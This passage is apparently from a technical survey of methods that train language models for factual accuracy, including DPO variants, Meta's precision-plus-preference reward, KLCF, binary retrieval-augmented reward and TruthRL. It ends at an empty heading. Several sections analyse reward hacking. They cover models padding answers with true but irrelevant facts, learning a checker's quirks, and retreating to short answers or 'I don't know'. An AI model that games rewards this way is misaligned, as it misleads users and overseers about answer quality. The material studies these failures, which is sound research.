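*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) retrained FLAME's 70B models and confirmed only the factuality half of FLAME's main claim. The biography FActScore was 54.2, above the published 47.9, but the win rate was 37.7%, far below the published 51.2%.

The reproduction used substitute reward models and a substitute judge, because Lin and colleagues had not released their code or reward models and the original judge was no longer available. The result looks much like FLAME's factuality-only run, which was also more accurate and less helpful than the model trained on helpfulness pairs alone. The substitutes may have shifted the balance between the two signals. If so, FLAME's combination of accuracy and helpfulness depends on details that are hard to reproduce in another setup.

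The same researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FLAME and four newer methods. Apart from two results on long answers, no method significantly improved the model. This was a harder test because Meta had already post-trained the model, whereas FLAME originally started from a pretrained one. But a developer in 2026 is more likely to start from a post-trained model.

### Refining the pairs

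An answer that wins a factuality pair can still contain false sentences, and DPO raises their probability along with the rest. Mask-DPO excludes the false sentences in the preferred answer and the true sentences in the rejected answer from the loss. Because it works on whole sentences, in the first section's Kilimanjaro reply it would exclude the correct date of the first ascent along with the invented eruption in the same sentence.

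Masking raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68.4% under plain DPO to 77.5%. But the grader in that test had also labeled the training pairs, and under FActScore the gain was only from 23.4% to 25.6%. On biographies, the model's accuracy rose from 30.3% before training to 39.4%, while the number of correct claims fell from 16.8 to 12.2. Gu and colleagues report no win rates, so the effect on helpfulness is unknown. In their other experiments, pairs sampled from a different model gave only 59.4%, which is consistent with FLAME.

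Length can also bias factuality pairs, since shorter answers have less room for error. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) keeps a pair only if the two answers differ by more than 0.1 in precision and by at most 10% in length. The win rate of its DPO model still fell.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, combine factuality and preference in one set of pairs. Their method, F-DPO, labels every answer in ordinary preference pairs as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, it swaps them. If both answers have the same label, it keeps the original preference. This gives accuracy the strict priority that Vamplew and colleagues said a weighted sum could not express.

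F-DPO also demands a larger gap when the labels differ. With $\Delta h = 1$ for a factual answer paired with a hallucinated one, and 0 otherwise, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big),$$

where $m$ is now the rise in the log-odds of the preferred answer. Ordinary DPO pushes less as $m$ grows. With $\lambda = 100$, the value in the main experiments, the push stays close to full strength until $m$ approaches 100. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is only about twice as strong as ordinary DPO at the start, so the margin works mainly by lasting longer.

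Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven models, counting an answer as hallucinated if GPT-4o-mini scored its accuracy below 5 out of 10. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of them. F-DPO produced a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, and for Qwen3-8B it cut the rate from 42.4% before training to 8.4%, with a modest loss of helpfulness. With F-DPO, Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated slightly more than before training, at 11.6% compared with 9.8%. GPT-4o-mini had also labeled the training data, so the models may have learned to make some errors that it misses. On a sample, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with its own answer key, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with one right answer from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

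## Precision plus a win over the original model: Meta's factual reasoning reward

Ordinary DPO is also limited because the developer collects the pairs before training, so they contain the old model's mistakes and not those the model makes as it changes. GRPO scores new answers at every step. To use it on long answers, a developer needs a fact-checker that works in seconds and a reward that is hard to game. Researchers at Meta and the University of Washington aimed to provide both in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they posted in August 2025 and revised in July 2026.

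Meta's researchers started from a weakness of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. On six sets of questions that call for long factual answers, DeepSeek-R1's factual precision was 10 points below that of its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points below that of Qwen-2.5-32B. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time and R1's 55%. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code did not account for factual accuracy.

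### The formula and a worked example

For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}].$$

$T$ is the number of checkable claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number that web evidence supports. The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards detail. The third is a preference signal, equal to 1 if a judge prefers $y$ to the original model's answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ weights the detail term, and $\mu$ weights the preference term. An answer that does not follow the required layout, reasoning first and then the final answer, gets −1.

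The main model uses $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$. With those weights, two answers to one prompt might score as follows:

| Answer | Supported claims | Beats the original model | $F/(T+1)$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 of 40 | Yes | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Short | 8 of 9 | No | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The short answer would score higher on the first term alone. The preference term puts the full answer ahead, even though it has ten unsupported claims and the short one has one. A win adds as much reward as ten points of adjusted precision. This rate is the same for every prompt because the researchers used Dr. GRPO, which does not rescale rewards within a group.

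The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, serves as the judge during training. It writes its own answer to the prompt, then decides whether that answer or the trained model's is better. The judge is instructed not to verify facts, and the fact-checker ignores whether a claim answers the question. This separates accuracy from answer quality more cleanly than asking one judge to weigh everything.

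The extra 1 in the denominator has a larger effect than its purpose suggests. "Kilimanjaro stands in Tanzania" has a precision of 100% but scores only 1/2. The five-claim reply from the first section scores 4/6, or 0.67, and the same reply without the false eruption date scores 4/5. VeriScore's $F_1@5$ ranked the three replies in the same order, but this reward doesn't need a target number of claims.

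The formula also implies a rule for when to add a claim. If the model thinks a further claim is true with probability $p$, including it raises the expected first term when

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}.$$

In the full answer above, a claim is worth adding if it is more than 73% likely to be true. A detail weight of 0.01 lowers that threshold to about 72%, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to about 65%. A claim certain to be true is always worth adding, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

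### From two minutes to five seconds

The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes to check an answer, largely because it runs its steps one after another. The Meta team sent all of an answer's sentences to the claim extractor in one batch, ran the web searches at the same time, and verified all the claims in parallel. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B, running on 32 H100 processors, did the extraction and verification. The average time fell to under five seconds.

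Training used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. Checking those 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each, or about 22 hours at five seconds each. The faster checking required more hardware, with the fact-checker using as many processors as the training workers.

The researchers had Llama 4 write the prompts, using examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and LongFact, a benchmark of factual questions. They had first tried to pick fact-seeking questions out of WildChat, but a language model could not identify them reliably. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 of its own answers, each the most precise of ten for its prompt. They had given it two hand-written examples of how to reason about facts by recalling relevant information, rechecking names and dates, and leaving out anything still in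 doubt.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The figures below are averages over the six benchmarks. The researchers used the original VeriScore program to measure precision and supported claims, and GPT-4o to measure win rate. Training used different fact-checking models and a different judge.

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% by definition |
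| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO raised precision by 23.1 points and supported claims by 23%, and it cut unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. DPO reached almost the same precision, but GPT-4o chose the original model's answers over the DPO model's in more than 60% of comparisons.

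This comparison changes two things, because GRPO trained online and its reward included preference, while the answers in the DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone. A GRPO run without the preference term had a win rate of 43.5%. So of the 16.6-point difference in win rate between the two methods, about 6 points came with the move to online training and about 11 with the preference term.

The win rate also varied by benchmark. It was 65.2% on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four. LongFact had supplied examples for the synthetic training prompts, though not from its test questions. The results are still good, because on most benchmarks the model became much more accurate and stayed about as well liked as before.

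A published example shows where the gain comes from. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder, a figure for annual emergency visits and a deadly riot in 1839. The trained model left out the founder and the visitor numbers and described the emergency department only as one of the city's busiest. It also gave the hospital's address and founding date twice each.

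### What each term buys

The researchers trained five versions with different weights. The table gives averages over the same benchmarks.

| Reward terms | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
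| Precision, preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers shorter, though models usually game a precision reward that way. The model made more supported claims than before but still lost more comparisons than it won, because some of those claims had little to do with the question.

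Adding a small reward for detail improved both factual measures, precision and supported claims, but made the answers even less popular. A developer who tracked only those two measures would have picked this version as the best of the five. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had inflated both numbers with true but irrelevant general statements. The jump is oddly large, since a weight of 0.01 changes the threshold for adding a claim so little. The paper reports no variation between runs, so some of the jump may be due to chance.

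Compared with the precision-only model, the precision-and-preference model had 1.6 points lower precision and one fewer supported claim, but its win rate was 10.9 points higher. Those losses are small for that gain. The precision-only model is a poor choice even for someone who cares mainly about accuracy, because a developer could match its 69.7% average precision, with a win rate of 50%, by sending a quarter of prompts to the precision-and-detail model and the rest to the precision-and-preference model. As with the earlier coin toss, though, a quarter of users would get the padded answers.

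When the reward includes all three terms, the weight on detail determines the balance among them. At a weight of 0.01, the model made about four more supported claims and two more unsupported ones than the version without the detail term, and its win rate stayed above 50%. At 0.1, it made 88% more supported claims than the original model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%.

The paper presents a three-part reward, but its main model sets the weight on detail, $\lambda$, to zero. The researchers regard $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ as equally reasonable, depending on whether a developer wants direct answers or extra background. The experiments most strongly support a two-part reward of precision and preference.

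### True facts about something else

In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes. The researchers compare this to a model that recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

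This is reward hacking, and the formula strongly encourages it. An answer that states one true fact about Wildes and nothing else scores 1/2. Adding twenty true statements about immigration law raises the score to 21/22, or 0.95. Losing the preference comparison lowers the reward by at most 0.1, so the padded answer still scores much higher. For the answer with 30 of 40 claims supported, the model would have to add 25 certain but irrelevant facts to make up for a lost comparison. The preference term should therefore work well on questions the model can answer in detail, but poorly on questions it can hardly answer.

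Amatya and colleagues found answers of this kind when they retrained the model in their reproduction study. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Asked about the artist Kubota Beisen, the model wrote about Japanese art of the same period and scored 0.74. Both answers come from a run in which the preference term was left out by mistake, but in a second run with the full reward, the reward again rose with the number of irrelevant facts.

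It is less clear how much the reward contributes to this problem. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers. The model did worse on everyday factual questions, where removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision by 15 points, compared with 13 for the untrained model. Both figures are upper limits, because two annotators who checked a sample agreed with only 55% of the decisions to remove a claim. Meta's own fully trained model also won 59.8% of its comparisons on biographies, which would be surprising if its answers were often off topic.

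### Automatic judges and independent tests

Programs and language models produced every measurement in the Meta paper. The researchers acknowledge the lack of human evaluation as a limitation and attribute it to cost, since having people verify a single long answer costs an estimated $4. They also warn that training against VeriScore may teach a model that method's quirks. Using different models to check answers in training and testing helps, but both checkers followed the same procedure and relied on Google results, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

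Amatya and colleagues audited 300 claims. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. Its typical mistake is to mark a true claim as unsupported, so reported precision is more likely too low than too high.

Their attempt to reproduce the training was less encouraging. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on everyday questions, while the number of supported claims fell on both. Meta had reported gains of about 20 points. However, the reproduction ran for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward hardly moved during the run. The results, including the finding that the preference term made no measurable difference, are therefore weak evidence of what full training would do.

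The retrained model gave far more wrong answers to short questions, which the Meta paper did not test. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the original model declined to answer 81% of the time and the retrained one 41%. Correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2% of all questions, and wrong answers from about 15% to 53%. The hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, rose from 16% to 56%. This effect appeared after fine-tuning on Meta's released examples, before reinforcement learning began, so it came from the examples and not the reward. The examples all contain long, detailed answers, which may have taught the model to attempt every question.

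Results on other models are mixed. In *Only Say What You Know* (2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning using a VeriScore reward, which they credit to the Meta paper. The VeriScore reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score, which combines precision and recall, from 61.5 to 68.0, but changed the three Qwen3 models' scores by only −0.7, −0.5 and +1.7 points. The binary reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which gives credit only to answers without errors, did about as well. Meta trained only one model with its reward, a Llama, so its 23-point gain may not carry over to other model families.

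Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, object that neither detail nor a general preference identifies which information is missing. For each question, they wrote a checklist of the points a full answer should cover, then compared rewards that used the checklists with an adapted version of Meta's reward. The adapted version replaced precision with a score of 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise, and set the weights on the other two terms to 0.1 each.

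| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail, preference | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Support, checklist, preference | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

The detail and preference terms barely slowed the model's shift toward short answers, while the checklist prevented it but lowered accuracy somewhat. With Qwen3-4B, the adapted reward did not shorten answers, but coverage still fell slightly, from 0.459 to 0.418. The test puts Meta's design at a disadvantage because, under an all-or-nothing score, one unsupported sentence loses the whole support term. The incentive to say less is therefore much stronger than under ordinary precision.

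### KLCF: a checklist of what the model already knows

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (September 2025), Li, Wang and colleagues describe KLCF, a Baidu method that also uses checklists but takes them from the model's own knowledge. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the pretrained model, split them into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They removed duplicates and trivia from the supported claims, leaving a checklist of about eleven facts the model had stated correctly. They used the supported and refuted claims together to train a second model to estimate from memory whether a claim is true. That model was right 83% of the time on a balanced test.

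The training reward is

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{recall}} + w_2 R_{\text{precision}} + w_3 R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\, R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

If an answer states six of ten checklist facts correctly, gets one wrong and omits three, its recall is 6/10 and its precision is 6/7. The truth term is the average estimated probability that the answer's claims are true, including claims not on the checklist. $R_{\text{pref}}$ is the score from a small, ready-made preference reward model. The last two terms subtract points for excessive length and the wrong layout.

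KLCF gives a model less incentive than Meta's reward does to pad an answer about someone like Wildes. A single true claim gets the full truth score, because KLCF's average doesn't add 1 to the denominator, and facts about immigration law add nothing to the checklist score. Padding can still dilute a doubtful claim's effect on the average, and only the length penalty discourages this.

The method is also faster because it needs no web search during training. In Li and colleagues' test with parallel processing, it scored an answer in 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore. Building the checklists and training the scoring models beforehand took about 20 hours.

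Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with several sets of reward weights, keeping the preference reward's weight at 0.1 in each. Win rates compare the trained models with the pretrained model with ten example answers in its prompt. Factory is a benchmark of especially hard questions.

| Recall, precision, truth | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate | Factory precision | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
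| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.2% | 95.0% | 26.6% | 81.5% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 70.4% | 94.6% | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 76.1% | 49.2% | 43.5% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 79.3% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 15.3% |

The researchers chose the second row. LongFact precision was only about two points above the pretrained model's 68.5%, but recall rose from 0.61 to 0.78. KLCF mostly made answers more complete, whereas Meta's reward mostly made them more accurate.

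The bottom row shows that a preference reward with a small weight can fail to keep answers competitive. With the truth term as the only factual reward, the model lost most of its comparisons even though the preference reward was still in the sum. Recall helped far more. The win rates exaggerate this difference, however, because the judge, GPT-4.1, was told to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favors fuller answers. These percentages also can't be compared with Meta's because of that standard.

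Li and colleagues included the preference reward to keep the text readable, because they were training directly from a pretrained model without a KL penalty. When they applied KLCF to a version of Qwen2.5-14B that already followed instructions, they replaced the preference reward with a KL penalty. Precision on LongFact rose from 78.8% to 80.8%, and the judge preferred the new answers 97.6% of the time. They did not train the pretrained model without the preference reward, so its contribution there is unknown.

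## Rewarding only error-free answers: binary retrieval-augmented reward

When Li and colleagues applied KLCF to a model that already followed instructions, they dropped the preference reward and relied on a KL penalty instead. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (October 2025) builds its whole method on this change. Its reward, called *binary retrieval-augmented reward* (binary RAR), has no preference term. An answer scores 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise.

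### How the checker scores an answer

The researchers took prompts from WildChat that call for factual answers, stored up to ten web pages for each, and discarded prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. During training, a keyword search picks eight passages from the stored pages, and Qwen3-32B compares the whole answer with them. The researchers instruct Qwen3-32B not to count omissions as errors and to accept claims that the passages neither confirm nor contradict.

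The Kilimanjaro reply from the first section scores 0 if a passage states that the volcano has not erupted in recorded history, because this contradicts the reply's eruption date. The reply scores 1 without that date, as does "Kilimanjaro stands in Tanzania" by itself. An invented name for the cook on the 1889 climb would also pass if no stored page mentions a cook. This standard is looser than VeriScore's, which requires evidence for each claim, but it does not penalize true claims when the search misses the evidence for them.

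All-or-nothing scoring removes the incentive to pad an answer with true but irrelevant facts. Such facts raise the score considerably under Meta's precision term. Here they don't change it, because a correct one-fact answer already scores 1 and an answer that contains an error fails however many true facts surround it. However, an answer with one wrong date among forty claims scores no better than one that is entirely made up.

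### The KL penalty as a hidden preference reward

With no preference term, the KL penalty has to preserve whatever people liked about the starting model. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how it does this. When the reward is either 1 or 0, the formula becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)} \times \begin{cases} e^{1/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ passes,}\\ 1 & \text{if } y \text{ fails.}\end{cases}$$

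Every passing answer gains the same factor, so for any two of them the factor cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives a theoretical result that training makes answers with errors less likely without changing the relative probabilities of error-free answers. For example, if the starting model was three times as likely to give a clear true answer as a clumsy true one, the trained model still is.

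The penalty can even be written as a preference reward. Suppose earlier preference training produced the starting model from a pretrained model $\pi_0$, with a KL weight of $\beta_0$, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}} \propto \pi_0 \exp(r_{\text{pref}}/\beta_0)$. Substituting this into the new objective gives, apart from a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r_{\text{fact}} + \frac{\beta}{\beta_0}\, r_{\text{pref}}\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big).$$

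With $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.003$, the old preference reward has a weight of 0.03. That is usually too little to outweigh a contradiction, but the reward still ranks the answers that pass. The result comes close to "accuracy first, preference only to break ties", the rule that Vamplew and colleagues said a weighted sum cannot express exactly. This calculation simplifies real post-training. Also, because the old reward is frozen, it can preserve what people liked about the starting model but can't make the answers better liked, and its biases remain.

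### Why short answers still gain

Keeping the relative odds of passing answers does not keep their average length. Suppose the starting model writes five claims half the time and twenty claims the other half, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of passing. A short answer then passes with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and a long one with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. If training removes every failing answer and changes nothing else, the share of short answers rises from 50% to

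$$\frac{0.59}{0.59 + 0.12} \approx 83\%.$$

That is the favorable case, because it assumes the policy can distinguish the answers that will fail. On a new question it often can't, since a model that could identify a wrong date would probably not have written it. The policy may learn only to favor short answers, because they pass more often. If it can control length but can't identify errors, the odds of a short answer rise by a factor of $e^{(0.59-0.12)/\beta}$, which is about 110 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{68}$ at $\beta = 0.003$.

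The model also learns less from long answers. The researchers sampled eight answers per prompt. If each has a 12% chance of passing, all eight fail about 35% of the time, and a method that compares answers within the group gets no training signal from that prompt.

### Results on Qwen3

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that its developers had already post-trained. In the table, long-form hallucination is the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about real-world entities, many of them rare. Short-form hallucination is the share of all questions answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA (facts about entities of varying fame) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The AlpacaEval score is a length-adjusted win rate, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

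| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| RL, general model judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| RL, binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Binary RAR produced the fewest errors of both kinds. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance with 805 prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. Its long-form hallucination rate fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7% to 43.0%.

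Training on a general quality judge made long answers less accurate, as the first section's evidence on preference judgments would suggest. In one published example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. The training also improved preference only slightly, raising the AlpacaEval score by 0.3 points.

In the biographies, binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had evidently learned to leave out many of the claims it was likely to get wrong. This result is much better than the calculation about length would predict for a model that can't recognize its errors. On AlpacaEval, its answers became shorter, but its win rate without the length adjustment stayed at about 59%.

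The training mostly preserved the model's other abilities. Across ten benchmarks, including mathematics and coding, the 8B model's average rose from 61.6 to 62.2. Its score fell two points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

### A baseline without Meta's preference term

The VeriScore run in the table rewarded the share of supported claims and had no preference term, so it did not test Meta's full reward. Its drop on AlpacaEval is expected, since Meta's own precision-only model also lost more comparisons than it won. Binary RAR clearly preserves answer quality better than a precision-only reward, but it is still unknown whether it does better than a reward that combines precision and preference.

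Most runs lasted 2,000 steps, but the researchers stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 because its scores on general benchmarks were getting worse. Stopping early probably helped its AlpacaEval score and limited its gains in accuracy. In Luo and colleagues' independent comparison, the two kinds of reward did about equally well.

A variant that rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction is a closer comparison. It used binary RAR's looser standard of evidence but gave partial credit. The trained model wrote true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Having the same checker rate the whole answer from 0 to 10 also failed, because the model learned which styles the checker rated highly. Partial credit seems to have caused problems in both cases, though the first variant also differed from binary RAR in splitting answers into claims.

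### How strong the penalty has to be

The researchers also varied the KL weight. At $\beta = 0.001$, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contained errors but did worse on AlpacaEval. At $\beta = 0.003$, the answers stayed informative. The main results resemble the second setting, since AlpacaEval scores were almost unchanged. The lay summary of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* says models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers, but the model trained at $\beta = 0.001$ did.

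The formula for the best policy does not explain the difference, because it gives almost identical policies at the two settings. It multiplies the odds of a passing answer against a failing one by $e^{1000}$ at the lower setting and $e^{333}$ at the higher, and either factor is large enough to remove practically every failing answer.

More likely, neither run reached its best policy. Each step used 16 prompts with eight answers each, so 2,000 steps covered 256,000 answers. A stronger penalty slows the policy's drift, so after the same number of steps the policy has moved less toward short answers. If so, the safe value of $\beta$ depends on how long and how fast a developer trains, and 0.003 may not be safe in another setup. Wang and colleagues also saw answers shrink with an all-or-nothing support score, which is a similar reason for caution.

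### Full marks for "I don't know"

The shortest safe answer is "I don't know". It contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. The published figures are enough to calculate what happened on short questions:

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
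| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

Per hundred questions on PopQA, the trained model gave about two fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones. On GPQA, it gave nearly five fewer correct answers and about 22 fewer wrong ones. When the researchers required it to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training on both sets, so it had not forgotten the facts.

These are good trades, but the reward itself does little to stop the model from abstaining on everything. Let $R_c$, $R_a$ and $R_w$ be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering when

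$$p\,R_c + (1-p)\,R_w > R_a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_c - R_w}.$$

For binary RAR, the right-hand side is $(1-0)/(1-0) = 1$. Answering never pays more than abstaining, even for a model that is 99% sure, and only the KL penalty keeps it answering. If the starting model's odds of answering instead of abstaining are $O$, the best policy still answers more often than it abstains when

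$$p > 1 - \beta \ln O.$$

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered about eleven PopQA questions for each one it declined. With $O = 11$, the threshold is 76% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.003$.

The trained model was much less cautious than that. It answered 45% of PopQA questions and got only 40% of those right. Training had probably stopped well short of the best policy here too, and the training prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, where just "I don't know" is seldom a natural reply. Longer training, or training on many short questions, could make the model abstain much more often.

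### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models have the opposite flaw and score abstention the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to this scoring. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the threshold in the formula above is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds even for a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries.

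Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much as long as the scores that developers compete on reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues mathematically that a model that can't separate true statements from plausible false ones will also generate false ones, at a rate at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus some correction terms. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, if 20% of those in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get roughly 20% or more of such facts wrong.

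The bound applies to models whose probabilities match their training text in a minimal sense, which pretraining encourages. Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior if the reward favors it.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting $c = t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then pays when

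$$p > \frac{c}{1+c} = t.$$

A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Penalties for wrong answers are old, and several national exams use them. The newer suggestion is to state the threshold in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. A single model could then do well at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, the developer has to guess how much caution the grading rewards.

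The argument fits short questions best. For a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any answer with at least one falsehood as an error, which is close to binary RAR's rule, but they add that it would be natural to measure degrees of error. The link from test scores to model behavior is also indirect. The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), blames evaluation in its title. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says more carefully that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A reward used in training acts directly on the model, so it allows a cleaner test.

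### TruthRL's three-way reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *TruthRL*, using GRPO to train models on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and comparing two rewards. The two-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence.

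When a GRPO group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-way reward gives them all −1 and the model learns nothing from the group, while the three-way reward favors the abstentions. If the group has at least one correct answer, the three-way reward discourages abstention only for some mixes of correct and wrong answers, although Wei and colleagues describe such groups as discouraging it. With rewards of 1, 0, −1 and −1, the mean is −0.25, so the abstention has a positive advantage of about 0.30. Its advantage turns negative only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the same 50% threshold, estimated from the model's own samples.

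The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over CRAG and three benchmarks that supplied no training questions.

| Training | Retrieved passages | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8% |
| Two-way reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 37% |
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 15% |
| Two-way reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
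| Three-way reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 49% |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. It also produced the most correct answers in both settings, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it. Without retrieved passages, that choice would raise the share of questions answered incorrectly from 21% to 63%, and the share answered correctly by about six percentage points.

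The model seems to have learned something about when it lacks knowledge, rather than just to abstain more often. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-way model was wrong on nearly all of them. On grade-school mathematics, which was not part of the training, it abstained on only 2.7% of problems, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. A model trained with R-Tuning, an older method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong before fine-tuning, abstained on 91% of the same problems.

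Online training also mattered. With passages, wrong answers averaged 51.1% after ordinary DPO. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

### Setting the price of abstention

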